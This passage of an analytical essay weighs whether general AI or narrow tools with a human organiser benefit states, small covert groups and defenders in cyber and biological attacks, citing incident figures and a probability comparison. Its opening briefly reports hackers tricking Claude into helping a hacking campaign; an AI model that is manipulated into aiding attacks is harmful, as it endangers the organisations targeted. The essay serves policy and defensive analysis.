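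Other states have no such head start. The Chinese hackers of 2025 used the same Claude as everyone else and had to trick it into helping them. A government with no leading AI company and no good way to steal from one might get a new model only slightly before criminals do, or at the same time.

States already do much of the serious hacking. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* that the agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75 percent of them to states. The figure leaves out most ordinary crime and predates the autumn rise.

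Whether states also gain more depends on how one measures the gain. Suppose AI makes six of an attack's eight steps certain. A state that succeeds at each step with probability 0.95 would raise its overall chance of success from 0.66 to 0.90. A weak group that succeeds at each step half the time would raise its chance from 0.004 to 0.25. Both gain about 24 percentage points, but the group's chance becomes 64 times as high.

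The result changes if the other two steps need trained people or a secure site. If the group succeeds at each of those steps only one time in ten, its overall chance rises only to 0.01. States would gain more from AI in attacks that still depend on trained people and secure sites, as most large cross-domain attacks do. In attacks carried out entirely on computers, weak groups could gain as much as states or more.

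If states obtain this capacity before criminals do, friendly governments and companies have time to find flaws first. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the volunteers and companies behind Linux had fixed more than a thousand in its core in a month. These fixes protect only the organisations that install them. Mythos, the model that caused so much concern, was a general-purpose model, although finding software flaws is a narrow job. Defenders may therefore want general AI because it is good at this task, even if they do not need its breadth.

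Breadth of expertise would matter more against a state that combined hackers, spies and missiles. Defenders would have to connect warnings from several fields, and general AI could help. But the Pentagon's experience shows that secrecy rules and rivalry between agencies often keep such information apart, and an AI system could connect only the warnings it had access to.

### Could a human organiser with narrow tools do as well?

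People have long integrated attacks without general AI. Mossad got engineers and sales staff to serve one plan, and criminals run ransomware attacks by combining services from several sellers. Smeets compares ransomware gangs to start-up companies. They all need a manager, but some outsource work to grow quickly, which makes the work harder to control, while others, like Conti, employ more people directly and grow more slowly.

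Vogel, who studies biological threats, describes one worry that narrow AI, such as biological design tools, might help create new agents, and another that general AI, such as language models, might give more kinds of people the information to use existing ones. Using a narrow tool takes an expert who can ask the right question and use the answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls researchers who asked a drug-design program for toxic molecules and got a list of tens of thousands. They didn't make any of them, so they didn't know which ones anyone could produce.

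| | Narrow tools and a human organiser | One person with general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise needed | A competent user for each tool | Enough to notice serious mistakes |
| Recruitment | Several willing and discreet people | Nobody, unless the plan has physical steps |
| Handovers | The organiser has to understand every specialist | The model can do much of the translating |
| Dealing with people | A good organiser's main strength | Depends on the one person |
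| Mistakes | Different tools and people make different ones | The model may repeat one throughout the plan |

A state already employs people who can use each tool, so it would probably lose little by choosing narrow tools over one agent that runs a whole campaign. It might even prefer separate tools, since they are more predictable and easier to control.

At the earlier 2 percent risk of exposure per person, a small covert group of five specialists and an organiser stays secret 89 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for one person. The group also has to find a good organiser. The Hear This Idea interviewer worried that the next group might be better managed than Aum was, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy favours loyalty over competence. General AI would probably help such a group more than narrow tools would, as long as most of the plan happened on computers. Nobody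 seems to have tested the two against each other, and in practice attackers mix them. The hacking tools the NCSC saw in the autumn were narrow products, but many ran on general models.

General AI helps a covert group largely by reducing its need to recruit specialists. Defenders such as hospitals and governments can recruit specialists openly and have them work together. Narrow tools with a human organiser should therefore suit defenders better than attackers. Even if general AI gives small groups more breadth, defenders may not need it to match them.

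Speed is a better argument for general AI in defence, because a committee can't respond to an attack that crosses a network in minutes. However, the NCSC's David Chismon has warned that autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on, and he expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The argument from speed also applies mainly to cyberattacks. A covert weapons laboratory takes months or years to get results, which leaves time for slower methods. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends export controls, which force a program to buy parts that may not fit together, and inspections, which can make it stop work and move its equipment even if they find nothing. Police unintentionally caused Aum to do both, without using AI.
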